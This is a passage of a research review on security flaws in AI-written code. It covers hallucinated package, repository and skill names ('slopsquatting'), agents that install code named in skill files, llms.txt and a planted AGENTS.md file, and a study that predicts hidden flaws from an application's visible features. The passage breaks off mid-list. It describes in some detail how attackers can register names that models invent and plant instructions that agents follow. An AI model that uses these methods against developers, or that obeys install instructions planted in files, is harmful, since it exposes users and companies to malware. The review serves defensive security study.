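The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and for running several tests, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on any single task. For all tasks together, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points in that group's results.

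Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found little difference in security between code written with and without an AI assistant. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, and half of them had an assistant based on a smaller Codex model. Three researchers then reviewed all the code together by hand, without knowing who had used the assistant. Static-analysis tools had made too many mistakes on the code to be relied on.

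Among functions that compiled, the researchers could rule out that the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was more than 10% higher than the control group's. The assisted group's average was slightly lower. Students using the assistant wrote about 60% of their code themselves, and this part contained 63% of their flaws. The assistant was therefore about as error-prone per line as the students, though students are not a high standard for secure code.

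In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took real C and C++ projects in which developers had introduced a known vulnerability, deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, and let Copilot continue. Across 152 cases, Copilot repeated the original flaw about 33% of the time and wrote the developers' eventual fix about 25% of the time. In the rest, it wrote other code that may or may not have been secure.

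Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. But they had chosen only cases in which people had failed, as in the SusVibes benchmark, so almost any programmer would look good by comparison. Copilot may also have seen some of the fixes in its training data. The study does show that a model and a person can make the same mistake in the same place fairly often.

The other two studies are easier to reconcile. Perry and colleagues found differences in Python and JavaScript, on tasks where a programmer could avoid the flaw by choosing the right library or checking the documentation. An assistant that immediately offers an insecure answer makes people less likely to do either. The one C task in Perry's study showed no clear difference in security. Sandoval and colleagues used only C, where students make many memory mistakes even without an assistant, and counted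 flaws per line, which favors a group that writes more code. The matched functions show the same contrast between C and other languages, but the agreement could be a coincidence given the two studies' small groups and old models.

### Frequency without correlation

When models from 2023 and 2024 wrote short Python and Java functions from a description alone, their code had more security findings than published human code. In C, the result depends on the model and on whether one counts functions, lines or only severe findings. The only evidence on current models is one test on unusually difficult tasks, which suggests that a gap remains in Python.

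The matched comparison does not measure correlation between programs. Each model wrote one version of each function, so the data can't show whether two people who asked the same model for the same function would have received the same flaw. The totals for each type of flaw don't answer this either, because human flaws are also concentrated in a few types. Three types account for 86% of the findings in human C code.

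The closest thing to such a measurement comes from the student experiment, where Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory flaw, in which a program keeps using a piece of text after its memory may have been released. Of the 29 students with the assistant, 24 had the flaw in their final programs, and in 17 of those cases it first appeared in one of the assistant's suggestions. But all the students had the same assignment, and the researchers traced the flaw only in the assisted group, so it isn't clear how many would have made the same mistake on their own.

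## Package names that do not exist: the 2025 study and its 2026 repeat

It is easier to measure how often models repeat an invented package name than a security flaw. Package names can be compared exactly, while researchers can disagree about whether two vulnerable functions have the same flaw. Anyone can also check whether a package exists by looking it up in the registry.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of package hallucinations. It came out in June 2024 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test on newer models and looked more closely at which hallucinated names the models had in common.

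### How the 2025 study collected names

The researchers tested 16 models, most of them among the best at coding in January 2024. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, and 13 were open models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered about 19,200 prompts in Python, and 14 of them also answered the same number in JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total. Half of the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow. For the other half, the researchers used a language model to turn descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

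It is surprisingly hard to tell which packages a piece of code needs. A Python program loads code by the name of a module, and a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, a programmer installs the package GitPython but writes `import git` to use it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import statements and collected names in three other ways:

- They took names from any install commands in the model's answer.
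- They gave each code sample back to the model and asked which packages it required.
- They gave the model the original task and asked which packages would help with it.

Install commands appeared in only 7% of the output, so most of the names came from the two follow-up questions.

The researchers counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from their lists of all packages on PyPI and npm, dated 10 January 2024. If an attacker had registered an invented name by then, it counted as real, so the researchers may have missed some hallucinations.

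### Rates by model and language

The models named 2.23 million packages, counting repeats, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) did not exist. The commercial models averaged 5.2% and the open ones 21.7%. These percentages are shares of the packages named, not of the code samples. The Decoder's *Slopsquatting* wrongly states in its headline that one in five AI code snippets contains fake libraries. The researchers collected almost four names per code sample, so the share of samples with at least one invented name could be quite different.

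The table gives the rates for the commercial models and three open ones, including the best and worst open model in each language. The number after an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Python (%) | JavaScript (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 14.3 | 14.9 |
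| CodeLlama 7B | 26.1 | 35.7 |

Asking a model directly for a list of packages might encourage it to invent some. This seems to have made no difference for GPT-4, because 4.0% of the packages in its Python install commands also did not exist. For CodeLlama 7B, the rate was 16% in Python install commands and 26% overall, so the follow-up questions may have made the weaker models look worse than they would in ordinary use.

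Rates also depend on the prompts. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, several times higher than Spracklen and colleagues found for the same models. Every model that Spracklen and colleagues tested in Python did worse on questions and packages that had become popular in 2023 than on older ones.

More randomness led to more hallucinations. At the highest setting, GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8% and GPT-4's reached 8.9%. But restricting models to their more probable tokens also raised the average rate slightly. In many cases, then, the invented name must be among the model's most probable continuations.

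The models produced 205,474 different invented names, few of which look like typing errors. Of the 76,489 invented Python names, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package name, while almost half differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. About 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages. Only 133 were the names of packages since removed from PyPI, so outdated training data explains very few of them.

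### Ten more runs of the same prompt

To test whether hallucinations recur, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back in all ten runs, and never came back in 39%.

A made-up package name is of little use to an attacker unless the model repeats it. A name that appears every time could reach everyone who asks the same model the same question. The test probably overstates how often names recur in practice, because it used identical prompts, and two developers with the same problem will usually describe it differently.

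Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, may also have affected the results. In the main experiment, the models answered the follow-up questions at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. The paper lists no separate temperature for the repeat test. If that test also used 0.01, part of the repetition comes from the low temperature, and users of tools with more randomness would see less of it.

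### Most names came from only one model

There was much less overlap between models. Of the nonexistent package names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models. This is surprising because the test included three GPT models, four CodeLlama models and three DeepSeek models, and models in the same family presumably share much of their training data.

The 81% counts each name once, whether the models produced it a single time or hundreds of times, so a few shared names could account for much of what users see. If shared names make up only a small part of what users see, an attacker would have to study each model separately, and developers could spread the risk by using different models. The 2026 study provides the numbers to check how large their share is.

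### The 2026 repeat and its corrected figures

In April 2026, Churilov, an independent researcher, gave prompts from the 2025 study to five newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered roughly 40,000 prompts once, half for Python and half for JavaScript, for 199,840 answers in total. The model providers' charges came to an estimated $1,160, which many attackers could afford.

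The paper has had four versions, and the most widely quoted numbers are out of date. Earlier versions gave hallucination rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and reported 127 universal names, meaning nonexistent package names that all five models had produced. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, repeated both results in October. They also appear in the abstract of a talk for a 2026 community event of OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. Version 4, from November 2026, lowers the rates to between 3.63% and 5.02% and the number of universal names to 104.

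The earlier numbers were too high because Churilov had relied on the registry lists from the 2025 study, which were more than two years old when the new models ran. If a model named a package published after those lists were made, the analysis wrongly counted it as a hallucination. For version 4, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries.

A live lookup can produce the opposite error, since a name that someone registers after the test will also look real. Registries record when a package first appeared, so the date can show whether it existed at the time of the test.

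The corrected rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models in the 2025 study, where GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of about 3.8% and GPT-4 about 4.6% across both languages. Taken at face value, the rates show that commercial models hardly improved in two years and that the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, caught up with them. But two of the five models, Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, are their developers' smaller and cheaper ones, and more capable models have come out since April.

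But the two studies counted package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements and asked the models no follow-up questions. Churilov's totals imply fewer than one package reference per answer, compared with almost four per code sample in the 2025 study. A model asked to list helpful packages will probably mention more obscure ones, so the 2025 study's method may have produced higher rates for that reason alone.

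Inferring package names from import statements causes errors of its own, which is why Spracklen and colleagues had rejected the method. If a model writes `import git`, the code is correct, but a program that treats "git" as a package name will not find it on PyPI and will report a hallucination. In the earlier versions of the 2026 paper, the eight Python names most frequently reported as invented all referred to real software that PyPI lists under a different name. Version 4 cites a public table that pairs module names with packages, but no such table is complete.

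Some of these cases could cause harm. A developer who runs the code without GitPython installed will get an error about a missing module called "git" and may well try to install a package of that name.

The same problem could explain the most surprising difference between the two studies. In the 2025 study, models hallucinated more in JavaScript (21.3% on average) than in Python (15.8%). In the 2026 study, they hallucinated more in Python. The earlier versions put the Python rate 2.7 to 4.1 percentage points above the JavaScript rate, depending on the model.

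Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming habits well, whereas names on PyPI follow several conventions and are easier to get wrong. Another possible explanation is that reading import statements produces false alarms mostly in Python, because JavaScript programs normally load a package under the name used to install it. Separating the two explanations would require applying both counting methods to the same answers.

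### A few shared names make up much of the total

A common way to compare two sets is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two sets is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose two models each invent 100 names, and 36 of these are the same. Together they have invented 164 different names, so the Jaccard similarity is 36/164, or about 0.22. The average over the ten possible pairs of models in the 2026 study was 0.219, about the same as in this example.

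The corrections hardly changed that average, which had been 0.222. In the earlier versions, the two Claude models overlapped least of any pair, at 0.179, which fits the 2025 finding that models in one family can invent quite different names. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most, at 0.343.

Each name counts once in both the Jaccard similarity and the 81% from the 2025 study. Counting how often the names came up gives a different result. The values in the last column come from division.

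| | Different names | Mentions | Mentions per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal names | 104 | 2,699 | 26 |
| All other invented names | 2,178 | 3,664 | 1.7 |
| Total | 2,282 | 6,363 | 2.8 |

The universal names make up less than 5% of the invented names but about 42% of the mentions. Most of the other names came up only once or twice in nearly 200,000 answers. So most names can be specific to one model while users of different models still often run into the same ones. The 2025 data may well contain the same pattern, but Spracklen and colleagues did not report a share of mentions.

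Some of this contrast follows from the definition. A universal name must come up at least five times, once per model, and a name that comes up often has more chances to appear in every model's answers. The models also did not have to produce the name in response to the same prompt. The 42% is therefore not the probability that a developer who switches models will get the same invented name again. An attacker who registers a universal name could still reach users of all four companies' models at once, as Churilov points out.

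Neither study had a human comparison group. People misremember package names too, and typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a likely misspelling of a real package, works only because many people make the same typing errors. The models shared far more invented names than independent guessing could produce, since there are so many possible names. But nobody has measured how many invented names programmers would share if they wrote code for these prompts from memory.

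### Why models from different companies invent the same name

Churilov suggests two causes. One is that the models learn from the same public text. If enough tutorials call a package by its module name, or get its name wrong in the same way, every company that collects those tutorials will train its model on the mistake. A company's safety work on its own model would not necessarily remove the error, because the wrong name looks well established in the data.

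The other is that models extend naming conventions too far. On npm, a name can begin with a scope, a prefix that belongs to one person or organisation. Programs built with Ember, a framework for web applications, load parts of the framework under names such as `@ember/service`. These look like packages you could install separately, but they come as part of a larger one.

The study did not test either explanation. Doing so would require access to the training data, or an experiment that trains models with and without the misleading text. Both explanations are plausible, and both mostly concern names that are correct in one place and wrong in another. For such names, some of the agreement between models may be agreement on correct code that the analysis counts as a package reference. This matters for the 42%, because frequent module names are the ones that every model would write.

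### Names that outsiders cannot register

An invented name is dangerous only if an attacker can register it. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the original list of 127 universal names to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that monitors packages for malware. PyPI's team reported that outsiders could register 41 of the 109 Python names. Socket judged that attackers could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names.

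PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and also rejects a new name that is too similar to an existing one, such as one that differs only in its hyphens or in characters that look alike, like the letter l and the digit 1. PyPI's rules block the name "git", so a developer who tries to install it gets an error instead of malware.

Four of the six JavaScript names that Socket ruled out were in Ember's scope, where only the organisation that owns it can publish. Another was a package that somebody had already published, and the last was a placeholder that npm uses to block a name for security reasons.

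This left a total of 53 names that an attacker could have registered. The press still cites that number, but it applies to the original list and the state of the registries in April 2026, not to the revised list of 104. The two parts of the total are also not strictly comparable, because PyPI applied its own automatic rules while Socket reviewed the JavaScript names by hand.

Still, the review shows that registries can block a large share of the most widely shared names without knowing anything about code models. PyPI's existing rules had stopped 68 of the 109. Such rules will be less effective against the many rare names that resemble no existing package.

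### Six months after an accidental leak

Churilov had planned to keep the list of universal names private but published it by mistake in the project's public code repository on 30 April 2026, one day after sending it to PyPI and Socket. A copy also went into an open research archive, where people downloaded it 20 times. Churilov noticed the mistake in late July but did not remove the list from the repository's full history until 7 November.

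The leak created a natural experiment. If attackers look for lists of invented package names, they should have registered more of the leaked names than of the unpublished ones. In the six months after the test, people registered about 1% of the invented names, and Churilov found no detectable difference between the leaked names and the rest.

The experiment could not have detected a moderate effect, as a rough calculation shows. Outsiders could register only about 53 of the leaked names. At a registration rate of 1%, the expected number of registrations would be about 0.5. If the leak had tripled that rate, the expected number would still be below two, with about a one-in-five chance of no registrations at all.

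Unlike the others, the leaked names were also ones that all five models produced, so attackers who query models themselves would find them first, with or without a leak. The archived copy had so few downloads that it isn't clear any attacker saw the list. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone published such a list where attackers would notice it.

The 1% is not a rate of attacks either, because developers publish thousands of legitimate packages, and some will happen to choose a name that a model has also invented. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), another study of package hallucinations, mentions that people have also registered names to keep attackers from taking them. Churilov found malware in at least one package that someone registered under an invented name after the models had produced it. This confirms that malware can appear under an invented name, but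 one case is not enough to tell how common this is or whether the attacker chose the name because of a model.

At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. This is more worrying than the single new case because it shows that models steer users towards names attackers have already used. It does not prove slopsquatting, because many invented names in the 2026 study resembled those of real packages, and attackers were registering such names long before code models existed.

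Neither study reports how often anyone tries to install an invented package. The registries could find out, because they receive a request each time. According to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), Seth Larson, a security researcher, suggested the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025 during a conversation with the blog's author. They were discussing how registries' logs of failed requests could reveal which nonexistent packages developers were looking for.

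### Old prompts, small models and agents

The prompts probably make the 2026 rates too low. They have been public since January 2025, so some of the models may have been trained on them. They also cover questions and packages that were popular in 2023 or earlier. In the 2025 study, models did worse on topics that had recently become popular, and nothing in these prompts is recent for a 2026 model. Churilov did not write new prompts to check.

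Some of the individual rates are also less certain than they look. In the earlier versions, GPT-5.4-mini refused to answer or gave an almost empty answer to 32% of the prompts, compared with 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The analysis left out those responses, and the prompts that GPT-5.4-mini did answer may not be typical. DeepSeek's service does not let users pin a model version, and it may have switched to a newer one during the test or shortly afterwards.

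The 2026 study did not include small open models, which had the highest rates of nonexistent package names in 2025. Many people run such models on their own computers to keep their code private, and *Importing Phantoms* warns that these users may be trading one security risk for another.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested one of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 Python prompts. For 86 of them (29%), the model still recommended at least one suspicious package after a second attempt. The rate was between 0 and 10% for routine coding prompts, but 73% for the group that most strongly encouraged invented packages. The overall rate can't be compared with the 5% or less in Churilov's study, because about a third of the prompts were adversarial and the detector also flagged some packages that exist.

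Raj and Sahu's results do offer some evidence on recurrence. When Llama 3.1 8B failed twice, they passed the prompt to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases. The shared family may not be the reason, because these were the hardest prompts and the researchers did not try them on another company's model. The two Llama models also may not have invented the same names.

The most important gap in the 2026 study is that all five models answered from memory, whereas a coding agent can check the registry before installing anything. Churilov notes that such checks could in principle eliminate package hallucinations, but did not test whether agents perform them reliably.

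## The react-codeshift package and coding agents that fetch invented resources

In October 2025, someone added 47 skill files to a public project on GitHub. A skill file is a text file of instructions that a coding agent loads for a task. A language model had written the files, and at least two contained an instruction to run a package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. By January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained the instruction.

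Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found the name and registered it on npm before an attacker could. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen calls it a real case of slopsquatting, but no one else took the name, and the package was harmless. This defensive registration differs from a demonstration, in which researchers show that an attack would work, and from an attack that has harmed someone.

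### A name that spread by copying

The invented name "react-codeshift" looks like a blend of jscodeshift and react-codemod, which are both real. Jscodeshift is a Facebook tool that makes automatic changes to JavaScript code, and react-codemod does the same for programs built with React, a popular library for web pages.

The skill files contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that comes with npm. If a package isn't already on the computer, npx downloads it and then runs it. npx prompts for confirmation before downloading, but Eriksen expects agents to agree, as most people would. npm's later block on install scripts would not have been enough to stop a malicious version, because npx runs the package itself.

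Eriksen traced all 237 repositories back to a single commit of 17 October 2025. Nearly all were forks, complete copies of a project that GitHub users can make with one click. About 100 kept the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese without correcting the package name. None of the repositories was a major project.

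The same mistake appeared in all 237 repositories because people copied one batch of generated files. In contrast, five models each separately produced the universal names in the previous section. Eriksen doesn't report asking other models for the same kind of instructions, so this case can't show whether they would have invented the same name.

The number of copies is also a poor measure of how many agents were at risk, since people fork projects for many reasons and may never use the files. Anyone can easily find copied mistakes by searching GitHub for the exact name, but correcting the original file does not correct the forks.

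### What download counts can show

On the day Eriksen registered react-codeshift, npm recorded about 74 downloads. Over the next five days it recorded 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. According to Eriksen, a new package that nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and none after that. Eriksen therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files.

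That is a reasonable guess, but download counts don't identify who or what made the request. A developer typing the command by hand would look the same as an agent, and so would a scanner that downloaded the package late. There were only 12 of these downloads.

An earlier registration attracted far more downloads. In late 2023, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called huggingface-cli, and he published an empty package under that name. Lasso reported more than 30,000 downloads in about three months, which it regarded as genuine rather than scanner traffic. The install command also appeared in the instructions for an Alibaba research project.

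But huggingface-cli was also a real command that came with the huggingface_hub package. Someone who knew the command could easily guess the wrong package name without a model's help. The downloads show that many people or machines tried to install the package, but they don't show how many did so because of a hallucination.

The same problem affects many other package names. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database tool's documentation in July 2025 and getting an error because the package it named did not exist. Eriksen then searched npm for other npx commands that named nonexistent packages. Aikido registered 14 of the names that month and another 114 in January 2026. Together, the 128 packages had 121,539 downloads in seven months.

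Three names account for 79% of that total. Eriksen gives separate counts for 14 names, and subtracting them leaves about 13,400 downloads for the other 114, an average of about 117 each. Scanners alone produce 60 to 100 downloads each time someone publishes a version, so most of these names may have had hardly any real users.

The three popular names are all commands installed by real packages with different names. For example, the package dependency-cruiser installs a command called depcruise. Running `npx depcruise` works on a computer that has the package, but on any other computer npx looks for a package called depcruise. Eriksen collected the names from documentation and scripts and doesn't blame models for them. People can create this weakness without AI, and such a reference can attract thousands of downloads a week.

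### Dead references in files for agents

In August 2026, a different group of researchers identified what was installing their packages. They examined llms.txt files, in which websites describe their contents for AI agents, often with installation instructions. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of these files, two thirds of them generated by a plugin.

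The researchers scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies, according to Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026). They found 8,265 such files. Of these, 120 (about 1.5%), each on a different site, referred to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted the researchers' server.

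Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had run one of the packages. A few dozen more responses followed, from other large companies and from start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had launched the installation, and these included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. These records are much stronger evidence about agents than the react-codeshift download counts.

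Reports of the study differ on some details. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the researchers' company as Pandex and gives 237 dead references in 8,565 files, with the first installation after four minutes. (The match with the number of react-codeshift repositories is a coincidence.)

It isn't clear how many of the dead references came from models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists hallucination, human error, renamed or abandoned packages, and copying mistakes as possible causes. The test does show that agents inside real companies will follow a document's instructions to install a package, even when the package's name was unclaimed until recently.

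### Invented addresses for new projects

Two studies from July 2026 tested what agents invent themselves. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked models and agents to download GitHub projects by name. A GitHub project's address includes both the owner's account name and the project's name. People tend to remember only the project's name, so the agent has to supply the account name. If no such account exists, a stranger could open it and offer a different project there. The researchers call this "hallusquatting".

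They first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without web search, on 15 projects. Five were famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, and ten were created in 2025 and were popular at the time of the test. Each model wrote the download command 100 times for each project. On average, the models got the address wrong 0.9% of the time for the old projects and 92.4% of the time for the new ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a new project, the model never named the right owner.

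The likely reason is that most of the new projects appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned who owned them.

An attacker can use only some wrong addresses. Of the answers about new projects, 27% named an account that an outsider could have opened. Many others named accounts that already belonged to someone, and some contained an obvious placeholder.

As with packages, the models shared few names, but some names appeared very often. They produced 1,616 different addresses, and of those open to registration, only 18 came from two or more models. But for one new project, which the researchers used in later tests, five of the six models gave the same wrong address in 76% to 87% of their answers. Unlike the copies of react-codeshift, these matching addresses were generated separately by each model.

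Agents gave the right address much more often when they searched the web first. In tests with Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4% of addresses were right after a search, compared with 0.9% without one. The agent skipped the search in about a third of these cases. The researchers didn't assign searches at random, but such a large difference is hard to explain unless searching improved accuracy.

Whether an agent searched depended on the model and on small changes in wording. When the user asked for the project directly, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs and got 12% of the addresses wrong. When the user asked for a command to download it, the same model searched in 2% of runs and got 98% wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, searched more often when asked for the command.

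Spira and colleagues registered the invented address of that one project and tested six coding agents on it. According to their ethics statement, the public version contained a copy of the genuine project, and they added test instructions only on their own machine, so the test was a demonstration with no outside victims.

| Agent | Model | Fetched the researchers' copy | Also followed its instructions |
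|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI, first test | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI, second test | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

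These rates are very uncertain. A result of 7 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 59%. The agents also ran different models and received different test instructions, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

The same study tested personal assistants that install skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. When the user typed the name of one popular skill, four models converted it to the same unregistered identifier in 38 of 40 trials. Across 14 skills, one model produced an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 trials. Each model had only ten trials per skill.

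The test conditions probably make all these rates higher than they would be in everyday use. The users in the tests gave only a project's name, but a developer who pastes in the full address avoids the problem. The new projects were only months old, so the models had little or no chance to see them in training. The researchers also chose the 14 skills because their names were easy to convert wrongly, so the 91% failure rate doesn't apply to skills in general. Still, developers do ask for new and popular projects by name, and the models did worst on those requests.

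Most of the companies that replied did not treat the findings as a flaw in their own product. GitHub said that letting people create projects under unused names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the models and agents. Anthropic said that its reporting programme excludes hallucinations and that the agents in the study were other companies' products. Google filed an internal bug report. ClawHub agreed there was a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving some names. It also pointed out that an attacker would have to get past its security scans, which the study had not tested.

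### Skills that nobody has published

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked for recommendations instead. They gave 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations, four of them models on their own and eight of them agents. A third of the prompts were real questions from developer forums. The rest described popular skills for the model to name. They counted a name as invented if they could not find it in the skill registries or in a skill file on GitHub.

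The share of recommended names that were invented ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for the agent OpenCode running Ministral-3 8B, a small open model. The average was about 36% for the models on their own and 37% for the agents.

All but one of the configurations could search the web, but searching often didn't help. Many of the invented names were ordinary descriptions of a task, like the name a model might give a skill that manages files. A web search for such a phrase returns many results but doesn't show whether a skill with that name exists.

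The percentages are easy to misread because they count each name once per configuration. An agent that recommends one real skill 500 times and two invented ones once each has a rate of 67%. Claude Code's rate was 34.6%, even though it made no recommendation for 90.9% of the prompts and produced 81 different invented names from 15,000 prompts.

Many of the forum questions also had no matching skill, so the only right answer was to recommend nothing. The average rate was 43.1% for these questions and 29.4% for the descriptions of real skills. Most of the models had finished training before Anthropic published the standard for skills in December 2025. Recent training data doesn't seem to fully solve the problem, since Claude Opus 4.7, whose data extends to January 2026, had a rate of 36.7% without web search.

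The study's totals also don't match. The counts for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338 invented names, but the paper reports only 5,669 different names. Different configurations can invent the same name, but this overlap is too small to explain the gap, because only 410 names came from more than one configuration. Even if all 12 had produced every one of those 410, the counts would add up to at most 10,179, so the two totals must cover different sets of names. Perhaps the smaller set went through stricter checks, in which case the headline rates may include some names that do exist.

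On its own, the smaller set suggests that most invented skill names are specific to one configuration, as most invented package names were to one model. The 410 shared names make up 7.2% of the distinct names and 15.3% of the recommendations. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that shared names come up unusually often. But as with the universal names, the definition alone could explain the higher percentage, since a shared name has to come up at least twice.

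There is better evidence that a single model repeats its invented names. The researchers ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most consistent, and so the easiest for an attacker to predict. On prompts where it invented a name, it gave its most frequent one in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs, and in all ten runs for 53% of those prompts. The open models averaged only 1.5 to 2.0 runs.

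About 15% of the invented skill names matched real packages on PyPI or npm. The models seem to have used names from a related ecosystem when they lacked a real skill name, just as some invented Python package names in the 2025 study were real JavaScript packages.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the whole sequence once. They published a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code had repeatedly invented, then gave Claude Code the original prompt again in an isolated environment. Claude Code recommended the skill and, when the researchers told it to go ahead, found the one they had published and installed it. With only one name and one prompt, the test shows that the sequence is possible but not how often it would succeed.

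### Malicious use

To confirm that a slopsquatting attack had a victim, an investigator would have to show that a model invented the package name, that an attacker then registered it, and that someone installed the package and was harmed. The known cases of malicious use establish different parts of this sequence.

The clearest sign that attackers are claiming names that models invent involves web domains. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that models consistently invent domains for real brands. According to Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, attackers are already registering these domains to intercept traffic. For packages, the closest equivalent is the malware Churilov found under an invented name, though the match may be a coincidence.

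Ars Technica reported that the llms.txt research also found at least one website directing visitors, human or AI, to a malicious package. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, connects a malicious npm package with Clerk, a company that makes login software. The companies that ran the researchers' test packages were not victims of this malware, so their number can't be used to estimate how many people it reached.

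In the PromptMink campaign, malware got into a real software project. The security company ReversingLabs found that a commit on 28 February 2026 had added a package to an automated cryptocurrency trading program. VPNCentral's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* reports that the commit named Claude Opus as co-author. The added package installed a second one containing malware designed to steal secrets.

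This attack is sometimes cited alongside slopsquatting, but it worked differently. The attackers had published their own packages, and the project included one of them. A co-author credit shows that Claude helped with the commit, but not whether Claude or the human developer chose the package. The project is a known victim because it contained the malware, but that doesn't establish whether its users lost money or passwords.

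*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes an attempted attack from October 2026. The company Forever Security found a file planted in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions for a coding agent to install an npm package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it could not determine how the file got there. Checking only whether a package existed would not have flagged this package or the one in the PromptMink case, because both were real.

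## Predicting hidden flaws from the model that wrote an application

Visitors to a web application can see features such as a login page, a search box or a file upload, but not the code behind them. If the model that wrote the application tends to produce the same flawed code for every login page, the visible features are clues to the hidden flaws. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, the most direct laboratory measurement of recurrence so far.

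### Six models and 1,050 programs

The researchers had six models each write 150 web applications from requests in the WebGenBench benchmark and 25 smaller programs from another benchmark, E2EDev. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok Code, and Composer, from the company behind the Cursor coding tool. The web applications were online shops, blogs, social networks, dashboards and internal company tools.

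The researchers also reworded 25 of the WebGenBench requests four ways each, so each model wrote five versions of each application. They used these 125 applications per model to learn which flaws each model tends to write. They kept another 25 applications per model, based on different requests, for testing.

Kordonsky and colleagues used the static-analysis tools CodeQL and Semgrep to list the flaws. Their software then linked each finding to one of 59 features that a visitor can see, such as logging in, uploading a file or paying. This produced a profile for each model, which they call a Feature-Security Table, listing the types of flaw that tend to come with each visible feature.

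### Four measures of recurrence

The study counts a flaw as a combination of a feature and a type of finding, such as SQL injection in a search function. It measures recurrence in four ways:

- **Same feature:** of the types of flaw that came with a feature, the share that appeared in more than one program with that feature, averaged over all features.
- **Reworded prompt:** of the flaws in the five versions of an application, the share that appeared in at least two versions.
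- **Same application type:** of the flaws in the online shops, for example, the share that appeared in more than one shop.
- **Other application types:** of the flaws in the online shops, for example, the share that also appeared in at least one program that was not a shop.

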